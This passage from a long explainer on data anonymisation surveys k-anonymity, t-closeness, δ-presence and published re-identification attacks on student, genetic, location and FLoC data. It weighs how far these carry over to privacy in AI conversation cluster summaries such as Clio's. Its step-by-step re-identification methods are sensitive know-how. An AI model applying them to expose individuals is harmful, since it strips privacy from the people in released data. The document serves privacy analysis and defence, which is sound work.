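Li and colleagues therefore compare each group with the whole table. Suppose a reader first learns how common each condition is in the table overall, then finds Bob's group and sees how common each condition is there. In the first step, the reader learns about the population, which is the reason for publishing the data, but in the second, the reader learns something about Bob in particular. Their rule, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table.

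They measure this with the earth mover's distance, which treats distributions as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a larger share of people, or moving them between more distant values, takes more work. In a table with nine salaries from 3,000 to 11,000, a group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 has a distance of 0.375 from the whole table. A group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of only 0.167, because its salaries are more spread out. Both groups have three different salaries, so counting values would not distinguish them.

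With only two possible values, as in the virus test, the distance is the difference in the share of positives. A limit of 0.2 rules out the group that is half positive but allows one with up to 21 per cent positive, so a person's apparent risk could still rise from 1 to 21 per cent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between t and what a reader learns is unclear. Rises from 1 to 11 per cent and from 40 to 50 per cent are both a distance of 0.1, although the first makes the person look eleven times as likely to be infected.

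T-closeness does not eliminate the homogeneity attack either. If everyone in the table has cancer, every group has the same distribution of diagnoses as the table, so the table satisfies t-closeness. But a reader who knows that Bob is in the table still learns his diagnosis. Li and colleagues promise only that any such attack would also have worked on a table with no quasi-identifiers. They regard this as the best a publisher can do if it releases the data.

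Enforcing t-closeness makes the table less useful. A medical researcher wants to know whether a disease is more common at certain ages or in certain places, and t-closeness limits how much those differences can show. At t = 0, every group would have the same mix of diseases, and the researcher would learn nothing about those differences. Li and colleagues found in their own tests, on the data with 14 occupations, that a limit of 0.2 made the tables only slightly less useful.

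Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, found that ℓ-diversity and t-closeness increased group sizes much more in another census dataset, which had 247 occupations. With a minimum group size of 10, the average group had about 45 people. Also requiring ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised the average to about 450. A t-closeness limit of 0.4, looser than the one Li and colleagues tested, raised it to about 1,300. The number of occupations probably explains part of the difference, since a group of 45 people can contain at most 45 of the 247 occupations and so cannot closely match the whole table.

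### Two tables that are safe only separately

These rules all apply to one table at a time. Ganta and colleagues asked what happens when two organisations publish tables about some of the same people without consulting each other. In their example, an employer knows that a 28-year-old woman on his staff lives in postcode 13012 and recently went to two hospitals. Both hospitals have published anonymised records, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 6, and he finds her group in each.

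| Release | Her group | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, k = 4 | 130**, under 30 | AIDS (1), heart disease (1), viral infection (2) |
| Second hospital, k = 6 | 130**, under 35 | AIDS (1), tuberculosis (2), flu (1), cancer (2) |

If she went to both hospitals for the same illness, that illness must appear in both lists, and only AIDS does. The employer cannot tell which row is hers in either table, and either table alone would have left him with several possible illnesses. This intersection attack needs only the list of conditions in each group, whereas differencing needs exact counts of overlapping groups.

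Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census datasets, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. From each dataset they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately. At k = 5, comparing the two tables revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in the dataset with 14 occupations, and of about 60 per cent in the dataset with 247. It narrowed the occupation to four possibilities or fewer for more than 60 per cent and about 95 per cent respectively. Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness reduced the problem but did not remove it, because two varied lists of occupations may still have only one in common.

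The experiment assumes that the attacker can always find the right group. Some anonymisation methods guarantee this. For one method that does not, a simple rule of thumb found the right group for about 70 per cent of people. A larger k weakened the attack, since larger groups have more occupations in common. Adding a third and fourth release made the attack much more effective at small values of k but made little difference at large ones. So a higher minimum reduces the risk from intersection, but it sets no limit on what a reader can learn from several releases together.

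Ganta and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in k-anonymity, because its designers never intended it for independent releases. Sweeney had already warned about repeated releases by one publisher. In her example, two 2-anonymous versions of the same medical table generalise different columns. A reader can match their rows by medical problem and recover combinations of birth year, sex and postcode that belong to a single person. Her solution is to base each new release on the previous one, or to treat every column already published as part of the quasi-identifier. This works for a publisher that tracks its own releases, but a hospital cannot account for another hospital's table if it does not know the table exists. Some other privacy definitions, including differential privacy, limit the combined effect of independent releases.

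### What the algorithm gives away

Every generalisation makes a table less useful, so publishers try to generalise no more than they have to. Wong, Fu and colleagues showed in *Anonymization-Based Attacks in Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* that an attacker can exploit this. In one of their examples, Andre and Kim were born in November 1930 and five other people in December 1930. All seven have the same sex and postcode. The publisher uses a simple form of 2-diversity, under which at most half of any group may have HIV. Only Andre and Kim have HIV, so the November group breaks the rule. The publisher merges the two groups under the label "November or December 1930". Two of the seven people in the merged group have HIV, so the table now meets the rule.

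A reader who knew only the published table would put Andre's risk at two in seven. But suppose the reader also has a voter list with everyone's date of birth and knows that the publisher merges groups only when one of them breaks the rule. The December group cannot have broken it, because even with both HIV cases it would have had only two in five, so the November group must have. One case there would have been exactly half, which the rule allows, so Andre and Kim must both have HIV. Wong and colleagues call this a minimality attack.

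A safety margin does not solve the problem. Suppose a publisher wants nobody's risk to exceed one half and therefore allows at most a third of each group to have HIV. The November group now has three people and the December group has six, and two of the nine have HIV. If the publisher merges the groups, a reader can work out that both cases were in the November group, because any other split would have kept both groups within the limit. Each of the three therefore has a two-in-three chance of having HIV, which is more than the one half the publisher meant to allow.

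Plain k-anonymity withstands this attack because it does not use the sensitive attribute. If a publisher merges groups only because they are too small, the merger reveals nothing about who is ill. Wong and colleagues therefore use k-anonymity as the first step of their remedy and then alter some sensitive values. But k-anonymity is open to a related attack, in which someone who knows the method can sometimes undo part of the generalisation. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that this works only against methods that generalise as little as possible. Publishers very rarely use those, because the smallest sufficient generalisation is hard to compute.

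Anyone can check k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness from the published table alone. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls such definitions "syntactic". The minimality attack shows why relying on the table alone can be a problem. If the publisher had always grouped birth dates into two-month periods, it would have published the same seven rows, but the reader could not have inferred anything from the merger. What a reader can infer about Andre therefore depends on how the publisher produced the table, which the table itself doesn't show.

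### The case for k-anonymity

K-anonymity's defenders accept these counterexamples but dispute that they make it obsolete. In *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, Clifton and Tassa (2013) argue that publishers can deal with the problems by adding conditions of the same kind. They also point out a practical advantage over methods that add noise to each query's answer. Researchers can use a published k-anonymous table for any number of purposes without anyone having to count their queries.

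Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez defend k-anonymity by pointing to its original purpose. Sweeney wanted to prevent record linkage, the method she had used to find Governor Weld's medical records, and the 1/k bound addresses exactly that. Inference from the contents of a group is a separate problem, for which a publisher can add ℓ-diversity or t-closeness. They also propose that publishers who cannot tell which attributes an attacker might know treat every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier. This makes the table less useful, but the publisher still needs to change only the rows that are too rare.

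They recommend a stricter definition, called probabilistic k-anonymity, to deal with attackers who know the algorithm. An attacker must have at most a 1/k probability of linking a person to the right record, even with the released table, knowledge of the method and any outside dataset that includes names. A publisher can meet this requirement by sorting people into groups of at least k and randomly swapping the ages and postcodes within each group. A method that an attacker could reverse would not satisfy the definition, because it covers the method as well as the result.

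But this would not have helped Bob. If the hospital swapped ages and postcodes among the four cancer patients, Alice would be no better able to find his row, but all four rows would still say cancer. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez consider this kind of disclosure, attribute disclosure, arguably the most serious. In their view, finding someone's record harms privacy only if it leads to a confidential fact. By that standard, k-anonymity provably limits one route to the harm but does not rule it out.

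Clifton and Tassa also argue that data protection has never required certainty. US health privacy rules let hospitals publish a patient's year of birth and the first three digits of their postcode. If only one resident of an area was born in 1950, that person would be identifiable even though the hospital had followed the rules. Clifton and Tassa conclude that adequate privacy can be enough and that what counts as adequate may vary by field. This is a reasonable defence of group-size rules as a way to reduce risk, but not as a general guarantee. It also depends on publishers adding conditions on what the members of a group have in common, which a minimum cluster size alone does not include.

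## Whether the attacks carry over from tables to text summaries

Alice could use the hospital's table against Bob because she could find his group and everyone in it had cancer. A cluster summary has no rows, ages or postcodes, so she could not look him up in it. But people are in the same cluster because they raised the same topic, so if she could work out which cluster Bob was in, she would know what he had asked about. The danger from a cluster summary therefore depends largely on how easily a reader can work out that someone is in the cluster.

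### The two kinds of release compared

| | K-anonymous table | Cluster summaries | Safer for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers see | One row per person | A title, a description and a count for each cluster | Summaries |
| How the publisher forms groups | By age, postcode and similar attributes | By topic | Table |
| How readers find someone's group | They look up the quasi-identifier | They guess from the description | Summaries, if the description is broad |
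| Whether readers know who is in the data | Often | Rarely | Summaries |
| What determines the published text | A fixed rule for blurring values | A language model's choice of words | Table |

The publisher of a table groups people by attributes such as age, so whether everyone in a group shares a diagnosis is partly luck. Clio groups conversations by topic, which is often the sensitive fact itself, so nearly every cluster is uniform. A publisher can't fix this with ℓ-diversity, because a cluster of people who asked about ten different things would be useless to researchers.

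The members of a cluster all asked about the same topic, which is weaker evidence about them than a diagnosis. A nurse who asks about opioid dependence may have a patient in mind. The model's summary of the conversation may also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of 100 randomly chosen conversations by hand and found that 7 per cent were inaccurate. Still, an employer who suspects an employee of opioid dependence may act without proof.

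Most cluster descriptions contain nothing like a quasi-identifier. If the topic is debugging code, a reader can't tell which programmers are in the cluster. But a description can include an occupation, a type of workplace or an unusual combination of circumstances. If the description were "teachers with multiple sclerosis asking for lighter duties", the word "teachers" would help Mr Oakes find Dana, and the rest would tell him what she had asked.

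Machanavajjhala and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the person is in the table, which they note is often easy to find out. The Massachusetts records covered all state employees, so anyone who knew Bob worked for the state knew he was in them. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* distinguishes prosecutor risk, where the attacker knows the person is in the data, from journalist risk, where the attacker doesn't know whether they are. K-anonymity is the usual protection against prosecutor risk, according to *The Costs of Anonymization*.

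An attacker who knows that a person took part in a trial can be much more likely to re-identify them. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* compares the risk with and without this knowledge in 70 datasets. Every record had a re-identification risk above 5 per cent in 53 of the datasets when the attacker knew that the person had taken part, but in only 11 when the attacker did not.

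Readers of cluster summaries are normally in the second position. Finding out that someone's data is in a release is called membership disclosure, and Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that it harms privacy only if it reveals something confidential, for example because everyone in the data has the same illness. It would matter a great deal if Mr Oakes learned which cluster one of Dana's conversations was in, but learning only that it was among the 250,000 in a study would just show that she uses Claude.

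The other attacks on tables also work differently on summaries. Alice used her background knowledge to rule out heart disease for Umeko, but a reader of a cluster summary already knows the topic and would use such knowledge to rule out people. An intersection attack requires the reader to place the same person in a cluster in two separate studies. If each study sampled one conversation in a thousand at random, a particular conversation would have a one-in-a-million chance of being in both. The minimality attack reveals little, because Anthropic merges clusters that are too small, regardless of what their members have in common.

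### Sixty conversations and eighty nurses

Suppose a company publishes a cluster of 60 conversations with the description "night-shift nurses at small rural hospitals in one region asking about opioid dependence". There are 80 such nurses, and the cluster includes every matching conversation. A ward manager reads the summary and wonders whether Ruth, one of the 80, is in the cluster. The chance that she is would be 60/80, or 75 per cent, if the conversations came from 60 different nurses, but only 20/80, or 25 per cent, if they came from 20 nurses who had three each.

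The calculation comes from Nergiz, Atzori and Clifton (2007), in *Hiding the Presence of Individuals from Shared Databases*, who studied datasets that are sensitive to be in at all, such as a register of people with diabetes. For someone who fits a published description,

chance of being in the data = people in the data who fit the description / people in the population who fit it

The δ-presence rule sets upper and lower limits on the chance that each person in the population is in the data. It includes a lower limit because knowing that someone is not in the data can also be revealing.

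By this formula, Ruth is more likely to be in a cluster with more users if the description stays the same. A minimum cluster size therefore withholds the clusters she is least likely to be in. With a minimum of 50 users, the company would withhold the cluster if only 20 nurses had asked, when Ruth's chance of being one of them would be 25 per cent. It would publish the cluster only if at least 50 had asked, when her chance would be at least 62.5 per cent.

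A minimum of 100 users would prevent this, because only 80 people fit the description. So a minimum number of users guarantees that at least that many people fit the published description, provided that each account belongs to a different person and the description is true of all of them. This guarantee resembles k-map, a property Ted explains in *k-map, the weird cousin of k-anonymity*, a post on a blog about privacy research. A dataset satisfies k-map if at least k people in the wider population share each combination of identifying attributes in it.

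But k-map does not limit how many of those people are in the data. In *δ-presence, for when being in the dataset is sensitive*, Ted imagines a clinical trial for a chronic disease with five participants aged 10 to 19 from one postcode. Only five people of that age live there, so anyone who looks up the local population learns that all five have the disease. If the doctor changes the age band to 10–39, twenty residents fit, and the chance that any one of them is in the trial falls to 25 per cent.

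The company could do the same for the nurses by using a broader description of the same 60 conversations. If it left out the region, perhaps 4,000 nurses would fit, and Ruth's chance would be 1.5 per cent. Clio's instructions forbid locations, so they should already have this effect. If the description were "health workers asking about dependence on medication" and fitted three million people, her chance would be one in 50,000.

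A broad description also makes background knowledge less useful. If the manager knows that 15 of the 80 nurses have never used Claude, only 65 candidates remain, and Ruth's chance rises from 75 to 92 per cent. Ruling out the same 15 people from three million would make no noticeable difference.

The harm from learning someone's chance of being in the register depends on what the reader would have believed anyway. Nergiz and colleagues work through the case of an American employer who pays for staff health care. They assume that diabetes costs the employer about $10,000 a year per person and that a difference of $100 is too small to affect a hiring decision, so the employer's estimate that an applicant has diabetes should rise by at most one percentage point, from the national rate of 7 per cent to 8. If the register covers 4 per cent of the population, nobody's chance of being in it should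 exceed about 5 per cent.

The authors also consider an applicant who the employer knows is not in the register. That applicant's apparent risk of diabetes falls from 7 to about 3 per cent, so the employer could favour such applicants. Ted leaves out the lower limit, having never encountered a case where this was a real concern.

No minimum group size corresponds to a particular δ. Nergiz and colleagues used census records of 45,222 people to simulate a diabetes register of 1,957. To keep everyone's chance of being in the register at 10 per cent or below, one way of grouping people needed a minimum group size of 10 and another needed 1,015.

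To limit the chance directly, a publisher would have to know how many people fit each description. This is usually hard even for tables, because publishers rarely have data on the whole population. Google Cloud's *Computing δ-presence for a dataset* describes a tool that can estimate the number. Clio relies on the judgement of its auditing model. The model gives a 3, the lowest acceptable score, to text that might narrow identification to a few thousand people. But the model is given only the title and description, and a phrase like "night-shift nurses at small rural hospitals" doesn't show whether 80 people fit or 8,000.

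### When the data is a sample

Suppose the company samples one in a thousand conversations instead of including them all. If each of the 80 nurses had one conversation, the sample would contain 0.08 of these conversations on average, so the cluster would almost certainly not exist. A sampled cluster of 60 conversations represents about 60,000 in the full traffic. A description that fits only 80 people cannot produce such a cluster unless a few of them have an enormous number of conversations each.

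For tables, *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, about the release of insurance claims for a competition, also multiplies a group's size in the population by the sampling fraction to get its expected size in the sample. In a 20 per cent sample, a population group of 20 people has an expected size of four, so publishers who want at least 20 people in every population group can set k at 4. By the same reasoning, a minimum of 50 users in a sample of one in a thousand corresponds to roughly 50,000 users in the full data, if each has one conversation.

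The size of a group in the sample therefore shows little about how well its members are hidden. Ted compares two people who could each be the only one of their age and postcode in a study of 40 patients. One is 79 and lives in Eden, Arizona, which has about 20 residents and probably nobody else of that age. The other is 42 and lives in a part of Chicago with more than 100,000 residents, at least a thousand of whom are also 42. Both records are unique in the study, but only the first is likely to identify anyone.

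Sampling gives less protection to people who have many conversations on a subject. Someone with ten has about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them is in a sample of one in a thousand. People who have long conversations can also be less protected, because Clio can sample the model's replies instead of whole conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their comparison of languages. A conversation with 40 replies is then about 40 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply.

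Sampling protects the people in the sample only by making it uncertain whether they are in it. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, sampling makes a random target less likely to be in the data, but everyone in the sample is still at risk. If Dana's conversation is in the sample and the description contains enough detail, Mr Oakes can recognise her even though the company left out 999 conversations for each one it used.

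A reader can also estimate the full numbers from the sample. Suppose the description fits 80,000 nurses across a country, and 60 of them are in a sample of one in a thousand conversations. The chance that Ruth is in the sample is less than 0.1 per cent. But 60 sampled conversations suggest about 60,000 in total, and if each nurse had only one, three-quarters of the nurses had asked. The manager could conclude that Ruth had probably asked without knowing whether her conversation was in the sample. He would need to know both the total traffic and the number of conversations sampled to make this estimate.

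The risk to Ruth can therefore be high or negligible when the count is 60. To judge that risk, we also need to know how specific the description is, how many people fit it, whether the count refers to people or conversations, and what share of all conversations the company sampled. Readers may not have all of this information. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that outside researchers see the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. They know that a published cluster has met the minimum number of users, but the percentages don't show how many users it has.

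### One person's details in the description

These calculations assume that a description mentions only what the members of a cluster have in common. In a k-anonymous table, each person's details stay in their own row, and in a table of counts, each person changes a count by one. But a model writing a cluster description can include any detail from the answers it reads.

Suppose Ruth told Claude that she had been taking morphine left over from operations. Her facet answer could include this, because the detail contains no name or place. The model might then write that the nurses asked about opioid dependence, "including the use of medication left over from surgery". Only Ruth mentioned leftover medication, but readers see a cluster of 60 conversations. If the manager has noticed that morphine goes missing after operations when Ruth is on duty, he may be confident that she is responsible.

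A statistical office would withhold a table cell that counted only Ruth. The minimum cluster size applies to the whole cluster, so the description could still include a phrase based on her conversation alone. To apply small-cell suppression to text, the company would have to check that enough users had mentioned each detail in the description. Clio's auditing model can't do this because it reads only the finished title and description, not the answers they were based on.

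The rule that the title must fit most of the answers gives some protection, but the prompt does not repeat it for the two-sentence description. The description should summarise all the answers and be specific to the cluster, which a model could reasonably take as a request to mention Ruth's detail.

Clio gives its naming model 50 randomly chosen answers from each cluster. Ruth's answer has an 83 per cent chance of being chosen in a cluster of 60 and a 1 per cent chance in a cluster of 5,000. But if each person has one conversation, the model still receives 50 people's answers, and any of them may contain a rare detail. A larger cluster therefore lowers each person's risk without making it less likely that someone's detail appears in the description.

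Larger clusters also help because there are fewer of them. If 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters of 100, the model reads 50,000 answers from within the clusters. If they form 100 clusters of 1,000, it reads only 5,000. A higher minimum can therefore reduce the number of people whose details could appear in a description, but it does not limit what the model may write about any one person.

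The model might also mistakenly include a detail from one of the neighbouring answers it reads for comparison. Tamkin and colleagues describe no rule against using answers from clusters too small to publish, so a person whose cluster the company withheld might still affect the description of another cluster.

The comparison can also make a description more specific. If the neighbouring answers come from hospital doctors and day-shift nurses with the same problem, Ruth's cluster is distinctive because its members are nurses who work at night. The model should then mention this, although fewer people fit the resulting description. Dividing the data into more clusters makes the neighbours more alike and is likely to increase this effect.

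*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that details from one member's conversation can appear in a published summary, at least with an attacker's help.

Whether the minimum counts conversations or users matters here too, but in the opposite direction. If the 60 conversations came from 20 nurses, Ruth would be less likely to be in the cluster than if they came from 60 nurses. But if she were one of the 20, her three conversations would supply an average of 2.5 of the 50 answers the model reads, instead of at most one. A minimum number of users limits this influence somewhat, but it makes a narrow description more revealing about who is in the cluster.

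### Harm to the whole group

A summary can also harm people who are not in the cluster. A hospital manager who reads about the 60 nurses might order drug tests for all 80, including the 20 who never asked Claude about opioids. The manager would not have to identify who had asked. A higher count would make this worse, because it would be stronger evidence of a problem among the nurses.

Tamkin and colleagues list this kind of harm among Clio's remaining risks, but write that their privacy evaluations suggest it is unlikely. However, the scale in those evaluations ignores how sensitive the information is, so a summary that damages the reputation of a large community could receive the safest score. The regular audits and newer models they plan would not solve this problem if they kept the same scale.

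Privacy researchers usually consider facts about large groups acceptable to publish. Machanavajjhala and colleagues say that a hospital may reveal that it has cancer patients, but not who they are. Anthropic similarly argues that removing large-scale patterns would seriously damage the data's value for research. Its list of harms covers only small, identifiable groups. For larger groups, it expects researchers and reviewers to deal with possible harm when they design and approve a study.

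The 80 nurses would probably be a narrow enough group to count, especially as Anthropic accepts less risk when a fact is more sensitive. It considers narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming much less serious than narrowing one to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship. But 80,000 nurses would probably not count, even if the summary led employers across the country to distrust them.

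Tamkin and colleagues reduce the risk to local communities by not supporting geographic analysis. But they do compare languages, and they found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care. This finding is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same method could show that speakers of a minority language ask unusually often about debt or addiction.

The description may also make a group look worse than it is. Anthropic warns researchers that cluster names and descriptions tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations. If most of the nurses had asked how to care for dependent patients and a few had asked about their own drug use, the model might name the cluster after nurses' drug use. Employers could then suspect the whole profession of using drugs, even though most of the nurses in the cluster had asked about patients.

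## Attacks on real releases that met a group-size rule

The nurses and their ward manager are invented, but researchers have tried similar inferences on real data whose publishers relied on group size to protect privacy. They have attacked student records, pooled DNA, location counts and browsing histories, with groups ranging from five people to several thousand.

### Students in groups of five

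In 2014 Harvard and MIT published the records of 476,532 people who had taken their courses on edX, an online teaching platform. Each record gave the student's gender, year of birth, country and level of education. For each of 16 courses, it also showed whether the student had enrolled, how often they had posted in the forum, their final grade and whether they had earned a certificate. US law bars universities from releasing records that would let someone identify a student with reasonable certainty. To comply, the research team, guided by the universities' lawyers, made the data k-anonymous with k = 5.

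The team applied this rule within each course, so at least five students on a course had to share any given combination of gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts. Separately, at least five had to have taken the same combination of courses. But each student had a single ID number for all courses, so a reader could link each student's records across courses. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, linked them and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1 per cent, had a combination of attributes that nobody else shared. The team had never claimed to protect the full combination, although it accepted that outsiders might know every attribute in it.

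The team also accidentally broke its own rule. After making the course combinations 5-anonymous, it deleted more records to meet the other condition, which left 245 students with a unique combination of courses.

A unique record does not always identify someone. Many students had not stated their gender, age or education, so the only record that seems to match a person may belong to somebody else, while that person's own record has a blank. Only 9,125 of the 33,925 students with unique records would be unique however the blanks were filled, so the missing answers, rather than the group-size rule, protected the other 24,800.

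Cohen then considered an employer who wants to know whether a job applicant has failed a course. The team had left certificates and level of education out of its quasi-identifiers, although people display both on LinkedIn. Among the 16,224 students with at least one certificate, 732 had a unique combination of details that an employer would know, even allowing for blanks, and 333 of those had failed a course. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiter search, looked for 135 of these students and matched three. He is 90 to 95 per cent confident in the matches but could not confirm them, because an ethics board told him not to contact the students.

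Classmates could do something similar without LinkedIn. Everyone on a course could read its forums, and 120 students had a unique combination of message counts across their courses. Each of these students had between 23 and 70 classmates who had taken enough of the same courses to pick out the student's record and read their grades.

Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one after Cohen reported his first match. Three matches from 135 attempts is a low rate, and a defender of k-anonymity could blame the choice of quasi-identifiers. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez's advice to treat every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier would have prevented this attack. Cohen's answer is a second attack, called downcoding, which can work even when a publisher follows that advice. In his simplest example, four people form a 2-anonymous table:

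| Person | Old | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Withheld |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Withheld |
| 4 | No | No |

If both or neither of the old people had been rich, their rows would have matched and the publisher would not have had to withhold anything. A reader who knows that the publisher withholds as little as possible can therefore tell that exactly one of them is rich.

With more columns, an attacker can use this reasoning to recover most of a person's record. Suppose a group consists of nine people with typical values and one unusual person. The publisher has to blur every column in which the unusual person stands out, and leaves the others sharp. The pattern of blurred columns then describes that person. Cohen proved that, for data structured this way, an attacker can almost always recover hidden details in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed share of all records.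 This holds for any fixed k and for every method that blurs no more than it must. With a more contrived dataset, the attack works even if everyone is in one group.

The proof shows that k-anonymity can fail to protect people even when every attribute is treated as identifying, but not that typical tables are vulnerable. The attacker has to know how the data is distributed, and Cohen has not tried downcoding on a real release. He also knows of no standard software that guarantees the least possible blurring, which is consistent with Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez's point that publishers rarely use such methods.

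Cluster summaries have no rows for a reader to join and no ID number linking one user's conversations. The closest equivalent is a set of facet breakdowns for one cluster, as in the example of the single school employee.

### One person's DNA among a thousand

Genetic studies compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where people commonly differ. Until 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let anyone download the results for each group, including how common each variant was. Geneticists assumed that nobody could find an individual in averages over many people, though no formal minimum group size was involved.

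Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacker already has the target's DNA profile and wants to know whether the target is in the pool. For each marker j, the attacker calculates

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

Here Y is the target's own value, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because everyone has two copies of each marker. Pop is the variant's frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is its frequency in the pool. D is positive if the pool is closer to the target than the reference population is. The attacker averages D over all s markers and divides by its standard error:

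T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

If the target is not in the pool, T should be close to zero.

For example, suppose a pool contains 1,000 people and a variant has a frequency of 30 per cent in the population. If the target has two copies, her presence raises the expected frequency in the pool to 30.07 per cent. Chance typically moves the figure by about one percentage point, so this marker alone can't show whether she is in the pool. But her DNA pulls every figure slightly towards her own values, while chance pushes some figures towards them and others away. Over 50,000 independent markers of this kind, her presence shifts the figures towards her values by an average of about 0.03 points. The random shifts largely cancel out, leaving an average of less than 0.005 points, about a sixth of her effect.

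Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, showed that the attack's statistical power is roughly proportional to the number of independent markers divided by the number of people in the pool. Doubling both the group size and the number of published figures therefore makes participants no safer.

In simulations using 50,000 markers, Homer and colleagues could detect a person who supplied a thousandth of the DNA in a pool. They also mixed real DNA samples in the laboratory. In every mixture of more than 40 people (the largest had about 230), they identified all the members and wrongly identified nobody. They made these mixtures for the experiment, but they pointed out that the same method would work on published frequencies.

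NIH responded by restricting access to the pooled results in its database. Journal articles still included such results, and other institutions built public databases of them, one of which had about 75,000 page views a week. Participants at the National Human Genome Research Institute's 2016 *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data* heard that nobody had reported a privacy breach from sharing these results. They also noted that an attacker must already have the target's genome, which may reveal more about the person's health than their participation in a study would.

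NIH reopened the results of most studies in 2018. Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that NIH knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research designed to show that it was possible. Extra protection remained available for studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. NIH (2025) kept this position when it invited comments on a draft policy for research data. The draft would require access controls for many types of data, but NIH gave pooled genetic results as an example of data that typically should not need them.

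The attack would be far weaker against a conversation cluster. A dataset with 50,000 markers and 1,000 people has 50 figures per person. A cluster of 100 users with 20 independent percentages has 0.2, and would need 5,000 percentages to reach the same ratio. Visscher and Hill's result is about genetic frequencies, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but the difference is large. The attacker would also have little left to learn, because the attack requires already knowing how the model answered each question about the target's conversation.

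### Hourly counts of people in a place

Aggregate location data shows how many people were in each place at each time. Companies use it to make live traffic maps and predict customer numbers. Withholding small counts does not remove the kind of signal that Homer and colleagues exploited. Suppose a city publishes hourly counts for 100 stations over a week, up to 16,800 figures, and withholds any count below 20. If Dana takes the train to work from Monday to Friday, she adds one to at least 20 of these counts, because she passes through two stations each morning and two each evening. Rush-hour counts may be in the thousands, so the minimum doesn't affect them.

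Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, trained a machine-learning model to tell from such counts whether a particular person was among those counted. They tested it on two datasets of real movements, using both exact counts and counts with noise added for differential privacy. They concluded that the threat was serious, but that it depended on what the attacker already knew, how many people the counts covered and over what period. A longer period gives the attacker more figures about the same people.

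In one of their scenarios, the attacker has a series of past counts and knows which ones included the target. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) calls this unrealistic, because training the attacker's model would take hundreds of such examples and a publisher would have no reason to reveal who was in them. The paper develops a more plausible attack that does not need records of other people's real movements, which few attackers would have.

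Both attacks are easier because everyone always has a location, usually the same one at the same time each week, so one person affects many counts in a predictable way. But a sampled conversation belongs to only one cluster in a study, and Mr Oakes could not predict Dana's questions the way he could predict her journey to work.

### Browsers in cohorts of two thousand

The closest precedent for conversation clusters comes from online advertising. Advertisers have long relied on third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on many websites. In 2020 Google announced it would remove them from Chrome and proposed a replacement called FLoC, which would tell advertisers only that a visitor belonged to a large group with similar interests.

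Under FLoC, the browser listed the websites it had visited in the previous seven days and converted the list into a short code, which tended to be the same for similar lists. A central server sorted the codes into groups called cohorts, each with a minimum size, and any website could request the cohort number from a visitor's browser. When Google tested the system on millions of Chrome users in 2021, it set the minimum cohort size at 2,000 and obtained 33,872 cohorts.

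Google recognised that a large cohort could still be revealing, for example if all its members had visited a website about the same rare disease. It added a screen based on t-closeness. For each sensitive category, such as medical, political or religious websites, it compared the cohort's rate of visits with that of the general population. If the cohort's rate was more than 10 percentage points higher in any category, Google blocked the cohort, and websites received no number for its members. The screen removed 2.3 per cent of the cohorts.

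Google had chosen the limit after using Chrome users' browsing histories to estimate how many cohorts different values would block. A stricter limit would have protected more people but left advertisers with fewer usable cohorts. Google's limit, like any fixed t-closeness limit, was loose for rare interests. In its *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, Mozilla judged Google's countermeasures insufficient.

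The main weakness was that a browser's cohort changed over time. The example below, which Berke and Calacci adapted from Mozilla's researchers, has six browsers and a minimum cohort size of three.

| Browser | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every cohort has three members every week, so the size rule always holds. But after two weeks, only A has the sequence 1, 1 and only F has 2, 2. After three weeks, all six sequences are different. A tracking company with code on many websites could record the cohort numbers it saw on each site and use the sequence to recognise the same browser elsewhere, as it had with cookies.

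Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, tested this on 2017 browsing histories from more than 90,000 American devices, whose owners had agreed to the tracking in return for rewards. They rebuilt Google's method with the same minimum of 2,000 and divided the year into four-week periods, giving 305,312 sequences. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks, and 95 per cent were unique after four.

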